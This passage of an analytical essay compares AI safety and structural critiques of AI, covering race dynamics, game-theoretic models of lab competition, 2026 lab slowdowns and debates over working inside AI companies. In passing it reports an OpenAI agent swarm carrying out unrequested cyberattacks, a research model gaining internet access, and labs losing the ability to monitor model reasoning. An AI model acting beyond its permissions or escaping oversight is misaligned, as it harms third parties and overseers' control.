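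Drago and Laine's plan needs defences to keep pace with the weapons that widely available AI helps people make. Otherwise it gives more power to Bostrom's 8,000. The plan also needs time. In 2025 Drago and Laine estimated from existing trends that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. Models have since improved faster than that. Another LessWrong commenter argued that AI able to run the whole economy would itself be dangerous, which would make job losses a secondary worry. Drago and Laine expect slower progress in robotics to leave a period in which AI has replaced many workers but cannot take over.

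Economists have begun to study the subject. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores how human-level AI could concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk (an unlikely but extreme outcome) and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### What structural critics would add

These accounts share much with structural critique. Kulveit and colleagues claim that obedient AI can still leave people powerless, which is close to the structural critic's point about a warehouse model that passes every safety test. Both groups fear that ordinary people will lose their leverage, including the power to strike.

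AI safety researchers and structural critics disagree more about the present. Kulveit and colleagues call today's economies and governments "fairly aligned" with what people want, but add that they do not mean these systems are just. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, from Governing Transformative AI, reserves the term "extreme risk" for severe and lasting disempowerment of most people in the world, so a system that permanently disempowered a minority would not qualify. A structural critic would reply that the data labellers in Nairobi never had much leverage to lose, and that the danger for them is that their present situation will continue.

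Being needed does not always protect people. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers and used violence to keep them working. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need. But the history of colonialism also supports the safety researchers' fear, because people whose work the powerful did not want were in great danger. Patrick Wolfe, a historian of settler colonialism, argued in 2006 that settlers in America and Australia mainly wanted Indigenous people's land rather than their labour, and so tried to remove them.

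Safety researchers use colonised peoples mostly as an analogy for humanity as a whole. Bostrom writes that European ships and weapons could count as a "black-ball event" for Indigenous populations. Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art but have little influence over the states around them. Neither work examines whether the groups with the least power today would be the first to lose what they have. If disempowerment is gradual, its early signs may appear among people such as the migrants whose faces ICE agents scan. The metrics Kulveit and colleagues propose mostly compare humans with AI, so they could miss a loss that affects only some humans.

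AI safety researchers disagree about ownership. Drago and Laine praise capitalism and want more people to own a share of the AI economy. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership will protect anyone for long, and cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. If they are right, taking AI away from Big Tech would not be enough, because a public AI agency would still face pressure from rival states to let machines make decisions.

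Their argument also bears on when to pursue structural remedies. A union can win a veto over hiring software while a retail chain still needs the union's members to run its shops. If AI later does most of that work, the union will have much less to bargain with.

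## Whether profit or failed coordination drives the AI race

Kulveit and colleagues describe companies that hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, though all of them may come to regret it. Many people in AI safety explain the race to build AI in the same way, as a coordination failure, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all end up worse off than if they had agreed. Structural critics tend to think the companies are racing for profit, since the winner could make a fortune. If the problem is a lack of agreement, companies and governments need ways to trust one another, but if it is profit, somebody has to change who owns AI or what the owners can earn from it.

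### Moloch

Many people in AI safety learned the coordination view from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander uses "Moloch" to mean competition that produces results nobody wants. The name belongs to an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" uses it for whatever fills the world with prisons and smokestacks.

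In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake and each earns $1,000 a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so the pollution wipes out all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every owner has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, they are back to earning nothing.

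Alexander calls this a multipolar trap. He finds the same pattern in arms races and overpopulation, and he thinks capitalism is a big part of Moloch but not all of it. He also doubts that a strict government could end the competition, because it would lose to less scrupulous foreign rivals. He hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligence that acts on human values and is strong enough to stop the competition. The leading AI companies say they are racing to build something close to this.

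Real fishing communities often do better than Alexander's farmers. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had managed well for generations by watching one another and punishing cheats. AI companies can't easily see what their rivals are training until those rivals release it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the idea, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

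A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if $e$ is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $se$. But in the one case in $n$ where it would have won anyway, it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

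$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case where each team knows its own capability and the case where everyone's capability is public. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when $\mu$ is 2, meaning the spread in capability is twice the advantage a team gets from dropping all precautions.

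| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the danger, and adding more teams usually does too. The danger falls as $\mu$ grows, because skill then matters more than recklessness. Surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay in front. The risk is therefore high when the top two teams are nearly level, as the leading AI companies often are.

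This result covers only information about capability. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about precautions as a possible extension but do not model it. Inspectors who confirmed that a rival was being careful could well reduce the danger, even if a public ranking of the rivals' models might increase it.

Profit also affects $e$ in the model. A company that cares only about its own earnings gets nothing if either a rival wins the whole market or there is a disaster, so its $e$ is 1 even if its staff like their rivals. If the winner had to share its profits with the losers, $e$ would fall. Halving $e$ in the two-team race cuts the risk of disaster from 42% to 23% when capabilities are public.

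### The case that profit drives the race

Nick Couldry, who helped develop the concept of "data colonialism", argues in *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, 2026) that AI companies' own warnings are evidence that profit drives the race. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company was losing its ability to check models by reading their written reasoning. He also discussed models that improve themselves, which could leave humans with no control over AI's direction. Yet he proposed only to pace self-improvement, because he considered self-improvement the only way to stay at the frontier.

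Couldry thinks a company can see such a danger and carry on because people are developing extraordinarily powerful computing almost entirely for economic ends. In his view, the goals are wrong before anyone trains a model. He takes the fear of losing control seriously, unlike Brennan and colleagues, who treat human-level AI as a myth. The economic ends he describes include competition between countries as well as corporate profit. The coordination view is also meant to explain rivalry between countries, so the two accounts overlap more than his title suggests.

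In *Obsolete* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that the companies are trying to build and sell a machine that produces labour itself. Owners have always needed workers, who take years to raise and train, and such a machine would remove that limit. Lovely titled an excerpt *The AI Arms Race Is Not Inevitable. It's Just Profitable*.

*“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (2026) divides the alignment problem into four layers. The technical layer is getting machines to do what people want, and the normative layer is wanting the right things. In the economic layer, unregulated competitors will do only as much alignment as helps them compete. In the geopolitical layer, talk of foreign adversaries helps create the race it warns about.

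The last two layers are coordination failures, so Lovely doesn't deny that the companies are trapped. But while Alexander looks to a superintelligence to free them, Lovely looks to the public. He cites the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he credits with turning President Reagan toward arms control. Such pressure can come from unlikely allies. Jacobin's review *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* notes one of his examples, in which Elon Musk and a large service workers' union were on the same side against the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen.

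### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will choose. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. So A races either way, and so does B. Each gets 1, but each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

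Now suppose a tax cuts the lone racer's prize from 5 to 2. If B slows, A does better to slow as well, so mutual slowing is stable. But if B races, A still does better to race, so mutual racing is stable too. Two companies that are already racing will carry on unless each comes to believe that the other will stop. If A thinks B will slow with probability $p$, A should slow when

$$3p > 2p + 1 \times (1 - p), \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

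If a company gained nothing by racing alone, the confidence it needs that its rivals will hold back would fall to 25%, but not to zero. Profit determines the payoffs for racing and holding back, but which one the companies choose also depends on how much they trust each other.

Fear of disaster can also change the game. If racing might leave everyone with nothing, a lone racer's expected prize drops below 3 once the chance of disaster passes 40%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI going very badly at about 25%. At that level the lone racer would still expect 3.75 and have a reason to race. Although the payoffs are invented and can't show what Anthropic should do, the example shows how someone could sincerely believe in the danger and still race.

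Nobody knows the payoffs of racing to build AI, and the companies may have misjudged them. The research group AI Impacts points out that even if many people are building AI very fast, that doesn't mean speed is in their own best interest. If the companies are mistaken, "we have no choice" is a poor excuse for imposing risks on others or for giving up on an agreement.

Playing many rounds also helps, because A and B can each slow down for as long as the other does. With the original payoffs, this works if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. It fails if either expects to win permanently, and many people in the industry expect superintelligence to bring a permanent win.

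### Racing without shareholders

The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and the world's largest biological weapons programme. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its secret work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to America, recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still making them in secret. The treaty had no inspections that could have corrected this belief. In terms of the game, both sides could have slowed down, but one did not believe the other had.

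Communist states armed against each other as well as against capitalist rivals. China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, after Moscow had withdrawn its help, and the two countries fought on their border in 1969. This weakens the reply a structural critic could make, that the Soviet Union had little choice but to race because its rival was capitalist. The Soviet case shows that a dangerous race doesn't need profit. It is weaker evidence about whether a socialist economy would have invested so heavily in AI, since a government has to weigh growth against popular support and stability, and mass unemployment threatens both support and stability.

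Both profit and state ambition drive AI development in China today. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it supports chipmakers such as Huawei. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Alibaba answers to shareholders. The state can override those shareholders, as it did in 2020 when it stopped Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group from selling shares worth about $35 billion. So if Chinese companies keep racing, it is partly because the government wants them to.

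Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) warns against treating the race between companies and the race between countries as the same thing. The leading companies are competing for market share, where one company's gain is mostly another's loss. Countries can all benefit from innovation, and most are not close to building frontier models. For those countries, talk of an arms race mainly makes it seem that they have to choose between America and China.

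### OpenAI's search for money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no investors to repay. In May of that year, Sam Altman wrote to his future co-founder Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This supports the coordination view, because OpenAI's founders were already thinking about a rival before they had profits to pursue.

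OpenAI's need for money soon changed its structure. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise the billions it expected to spend on computing, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. SoftBank, one of its investors, had made part of its funding conditional on a restructuring.

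The two explanations fit different stages of this history. Fear of Google helps explain why the founders started, and the cost of competing explains why they turned to investors. Once investors had put in billions, they had their own reasons to want growth and could make further funding depend on it. A nonprofit could have done without their money by staying out of the race, but then it would not have built the leading models.

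### The slowdowns of 2026

In the second half of 2026, companies slowed down without a binding agreement, which neither company in the original game would do. OpenAI went first. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to Couldry's essay, the company also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release.

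On September 12, between the two pauses, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, he wrote, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
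2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Two days later, Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) that the heads of other large AI companies were joining the call. Amodei draws on both explanations, since he thinks commercial incentives drive a "race to the bottom" and looks mainly to coordination to stop it. Anthropic had also said that a pause by one company would only change the front-runner, as quoted in Downes's commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

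In November Anthropic slowed down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

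Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, however, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so most progress continues. Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment, in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would add about two months.

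Six weeks may be expensive for a company that wants to sell its next model, but two or three days barely affect its position in the race. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would give up that position for safety. Outsiders also have trouble telling what kind of delay it is. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. Another answered that an employee would expose a fake pause. Rival companies face the same doubt, and it matters more to them because they have to decide whether to slow down too. Embedded evaluators could help if rivals trust their reports.

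A third commenter gave a reason to race that has little to do with money. Suppose Anthropic believes that advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Anthropic would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. If every company thinks it is the careful one, they can all race for unselfish reasons.

Amodei hopes to use competition to improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this "race to the top" works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence,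 and considers even the best current practices inadequate.

The writer Cory Doctorow gives a less flattering explanation in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026). He argues that the companies lose money on every new customer, and lose more with each generation of models. Because customers can leave easily, he says, no company can stop spending unless its rivals stop too, so a moratorium would rescue them all. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026), he adds that the American companies would like protection from Chinese competitors.

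Doctorow also describes a coordination failure, but in his version the companies want to escape competition, and the public might pay for it through higher prices. His explanation fits the companies' enthusiasm for rules that bind everyone. It fits Anthropic's decision to delay alone less well, unless the company hoped to start a truce or to impress investors before selling its shares to the public. The delay doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company that feared disaster and a company that wanted relief from competition might both begin with a small, cheap step.

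### Capping profits, nationalising companies or signing a treaty

The explanations make different predictions about larger changes.

| Change | If profit drives the race | If failed coordination drives it |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on profits from frontier AI | Investors leave and development slows sharply | Companies slow only if they trust others to slow, and uncapped countries carry on |
| Nationalisation | Public laboratories have less reason to hurry | Governments race each other |
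| A treaty | Companies lobby for loopholes and evade the limits | Progress slows once the parties can check on each other, even if AI stays profitable |

OpenAI's experience is a poor test of a profit cap, because its cap was very high and applied to only one company. A low cap on every company would probably slow the race more than the coordination view predicts. Private investors supply most of the money for frontier models, and few of them would spend billions on computing without hoping for a large return. But a government that cared about winning could provide the money instead.

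America's nuclear weapons programme is a discouraging precedent for nationalising AI companies. A civilian government agency took the programme over from the army in 1947, and private companies never owned the bombs. The stockpile still grew from about a dozen warheads that year to more than 31,000 in 1967. Contractors profited from this growth and lobbied for more, but the main buyer was a government afraid of another government. Nationalising AI companies would remove the pressure from shareholders but could leave the pressure from abroad just as strong.

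Unlike a cap on the winner's prize, a treaty that imposes a fine for racing can make slowing the better choice for each company, whatever it expects from the other. In the game, a fine of 2.5 would do this by cutting a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2.5, and each company's payoff when both race from 1 to −1.5. A less certain fine would have to be larger. If inspectors caught only half of the racers, it would have to be more than 4.

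The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a treaty without inspections can fail. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked much better without abolishing profit. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which made refusing to join costly. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years but came to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. AI companies could keep selling their existing models under a treaty, but they have promised investors much more than that, so they would have a strong reason to fight it.

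## Whether to work inside the AI companies or against them

People who fear what AI companies are doing can take jobs there and argue for caution, or press for laws, lawsuits and strikes from outside. Many people in AI safety have taken jobs at the companies, while many in AI ethics have chosen to work from outside, some of them after trying the inside. The choice depends partly on why the companies race. If they are stuck in a coordination failure, one careful company might help the others out of it. If they race for profit, they will probably tolerate careful employees only until caution becomes expensive.

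### The case for joining

The simplest argument for joining an AI company is access to frontier models. Universities can't afford to train them, and the companies keep their best ones closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry. An employee may also notice dangerous behaviour during training and argue for delaying the model's release. If one company adopts a precaution, regulators can cite it when they ask the others to do the same.

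Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety (now called Coefficient Giving), acted on this reasoning in 2017. It gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI's backers had already pledged $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which it hoped to use to improve OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

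The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that some dangers appear only in the largest models, so a company has to build such models to study them. Building them requires money from customers and investors, and Anthropic therefore became a leading competitor in the race its founders worried about.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advised readers who worried about AI to consider jobs at these companies. One idea from its early writing was replaceability. If an engineer turns down a job and the company hires somebody 95% as good, the company loses only a twentieth of one engineer's work. A researcher makes a much bigger difference by persuading the company to fund a safety project it would otherwise have skipped. In 2024, after a string of departures from OpenAI, critics asked 80,000 Hours to take the company off its job board. 80,000 Hours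 kept listing safety and security jobs there, arguing that it still mattered who filled them.

### How AI ethics came to distrust the companies

Some AI ethics researchers also worked inside the companies. Whittaker worked at Google and Crawford at Microsoft when they founded the AI Now Institute, and Gebru was at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini published their 2018 study.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at MIT's Media Lab, turned against such cooperation in "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'", a December 2019 essay for The Intercept. Ochigame described three ways a government could treat a controversial technology: leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost them little, or restrict and ban some uses. The companies supported the first two and opposed the third. Ochigame argued that they moved the debate away from bans by paying for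 research on principles and fairer algorithms, and that ethics could therefore serve as public relations even if every researcher was sincere.

This explains why companies paid for the research better than it explains the research's effects. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested gender-guessing programs, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. That was the kind of cheap adjustment Ochigame had in mind. But campaigners also used the findings to demand bans. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to American police, at least for a time.

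Gebru had moved to Google, where she led a team on ethical AI with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she, Mitchell and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the environmental harms and biases of large language models, which were becoming central to Google's business. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google cut off her access in December and said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper left out relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

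Even by Dean's account, Google decided whether its own critics could publish. The paper still came out in March 2021, and the dispute made it far more famous than it would otherwise have been.

Whittaker discussed the case in her 2021 essay on capture and compared the companies' hold over AI research with the US military's hold over science during the Cold War. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla tried to measure that hold in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, published the same year. They searched the CVs and websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for evidence of funding from 14 technology companies.

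| Professors whose funding the study could trace | Took company money as professors | Took it at any time since starting a PhD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 84% |
| Those who had published on ethics or fairness | 58% | 97% |

The Abdallas could trace funding for only a little over half of the professors. If none of the others took company money, the figures in the first column would drop to 29% and 39%. The ethics group with known funding had just 33 members, so the gap between the rows means little. Professors who write about the ethics of AI seem to take the companies' money about as often as their colleagues do.

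The study didn't test whether the money changes what its recipients write. Researchers have tested this for the tobacco industry, which the study's title refers to. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Among authors with ties to tobacco companies, 94% concluded that it was harmless, compared with 13% of other authors. A similar gap in AI research would be much stronger evidence of capture than a count of grants.

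### What insiders have achieved

The best evidence for working inside the companies is the spread of published safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to stop training if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and in 2025 California made them compulsory for the largest developers. Outside campaigners and legislators did much of the later work, but they could point to what companies were already doing.

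Insiders also opened the companies to outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, but the companies still control what the public learns. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This was one of Amodei's reasons for proposing embedded evaluators.

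Amodei has also pointed to decisions that presumably lost Anthropic sales. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said in defence of the "race to the top" that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control.

But in early 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the promise that could have cost it the most, which was to stop training unilaterally. It reasoned that its competitors would carry on.

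### When insiders tried to stop something

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left.

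The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the staff stay. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and Toner and McCauley had agreed to leave the board.

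This was an imperfect test of whether insiders can stop a dangerous project. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Still, directors who did want to halt a dangerous model would have faced the same staff, who held shares in the company, and the same offer from Microsoft.

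OpenAI's safety teams did little better. According to The Next Web, the company promised 20% of its computing power in 2023 to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The successor team lasted 16 months. In August 2024, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left. OpenAI also set up a safety committee in 2024, but according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, only two of its five original members from the technical staff still held similar jobs at the company about a year later.

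Two more insiders gave up on working inside the AI companies in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the danger but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also said private companies should not be making this decision alone.

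Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but that he believed the company was trying its best. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). The three men disagree more about whether working at Anthropic reduces the danger than about the danger itself.

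If Anthropic could easily replace Coxon, his departure hardly slowed the company down, but it had an effect through publicity. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. An outsider could have written the same posts without anyone noticing. This suggests that working inside an AI company is valuable partly because people pay attention when an employee leaves.

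David Robinson, who left OpenAI later that month, had come from the other community. In 2016, at the civil-rights group Upturn, he co-wrote one of the first reports on predictive policing. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In The Atlantic he praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not outgrow its ability to manage them (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

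Matias (2026), who knows Robinson and calls him one of the most pragmatic people he has met, found it telling that even Robinson had decided he could not solve the problem from inside. Resignations are a biased sample, because people who are satisfied rarely publish essays about staying. But silence isn't good evidence of satisfaction. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed it, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

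Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), a Chinese news report on Robinson's exit, adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive material and denied punishing them for raising safety problems. Outsiders have little way to check the company's account, as in the cases of Gebru and Mitchell.

### The dispute over Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's move to go public in autumn 2026 brought the argument into AI safety. Many of its employees and early investors are effective altruists who plan to give away much of their money, and its co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Some of that money will probably go to organisations that assess Anthropic or lobby for laws to restrain it.

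In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have too many ties to AI companies to restrain them, and are too willing to let AI take over from humans. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead. The two charges are separate, because people can want humans to stay in charge or welcome AI as humanity's successor whether or not they own Anthropic shares. The charge about money is easier to check, and it also applies to some of the movement's critics. Williams's essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy.

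Membership lists would not be enough to identify who has such ties. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, describes effective altruism as one part of a larger formation that extends through philanthropy, safety research and parts of the AI industry. He thinks its members are good at expressing doubt as percentages but rarely question the framework behind those percentages, including who is entitled to set priorities.

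A second challenge came from the left. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), who ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, calls AI safety "a campaign to put significant checks on corporate power". The post argues that any law that greatly reduced the risk of extinction would also reduce the companies' profits, so campaigners should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be an ally. It says Anthropic's reputation as the good company is probably a branding exercise, citing a weak draft bill that the company had circulated.

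The argument is persuasive for a pause or a ban on superintelligence, which would take away what investors have paid for, but weaker for other safety measures. Better protection against model theft helps the companies that own the models, and Doctorow argues that even a moratorium could rescue AI companies from ruinous spending. Campaigners may therefore find the companies useful allies on some bills and opponents on others.

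Anthropic's defenders can point out that it is a public benefit corporation, and that a trust whose members own no shares can choose most of its directors. But OpenAI's directors had at least as much formal independence in 2023. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the defenders and the critics, arguing that a company can be the best available choice and still not be good enough.

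Some insiders try to limit their own conflicts of interest. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, though he recognised that his incentives might still be distorted. A reader asked why he would take shares at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. For someone holding $5 million in shares, a public warning that cut the share price by 10% would cost $500,000. Carlsmith's plan would make such a loss easier to bear but, unlike refusing the shares, would not remove it.

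Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the field for relying on a small group of clever people working behind the scenes, partly for fear that publicity would start a race. The fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But by keeping quiet, safety advocates left the public argument to lobbyists and populists.

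### Who pays for each community

Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, though the couple have since donated that stake. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many safety groups, led Anthropic's first investment round.

New money from Anthropic could far exceed these sources. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. One percent of that is $3.8 billion, about 80 times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023, by one estimate ($46 million). Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects billions to flow to effective altruism and considers this dangerous. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for increasingly funding other effective altruists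 instead of distant strangers.

AI ethics researchers have taken industry money too. Data & Society started with a gift from Microsoft. In 2017 the technology investors Reid Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar supplied most of a $27 million fund for research on AI ethics, much of which went to MIT and Harvard. Amazon agreed to pay half of a $20 million government programme on fairness in AI, although it had no say in which projects won funding. After Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell, the FAccT conference suspended the company's sponsorship.

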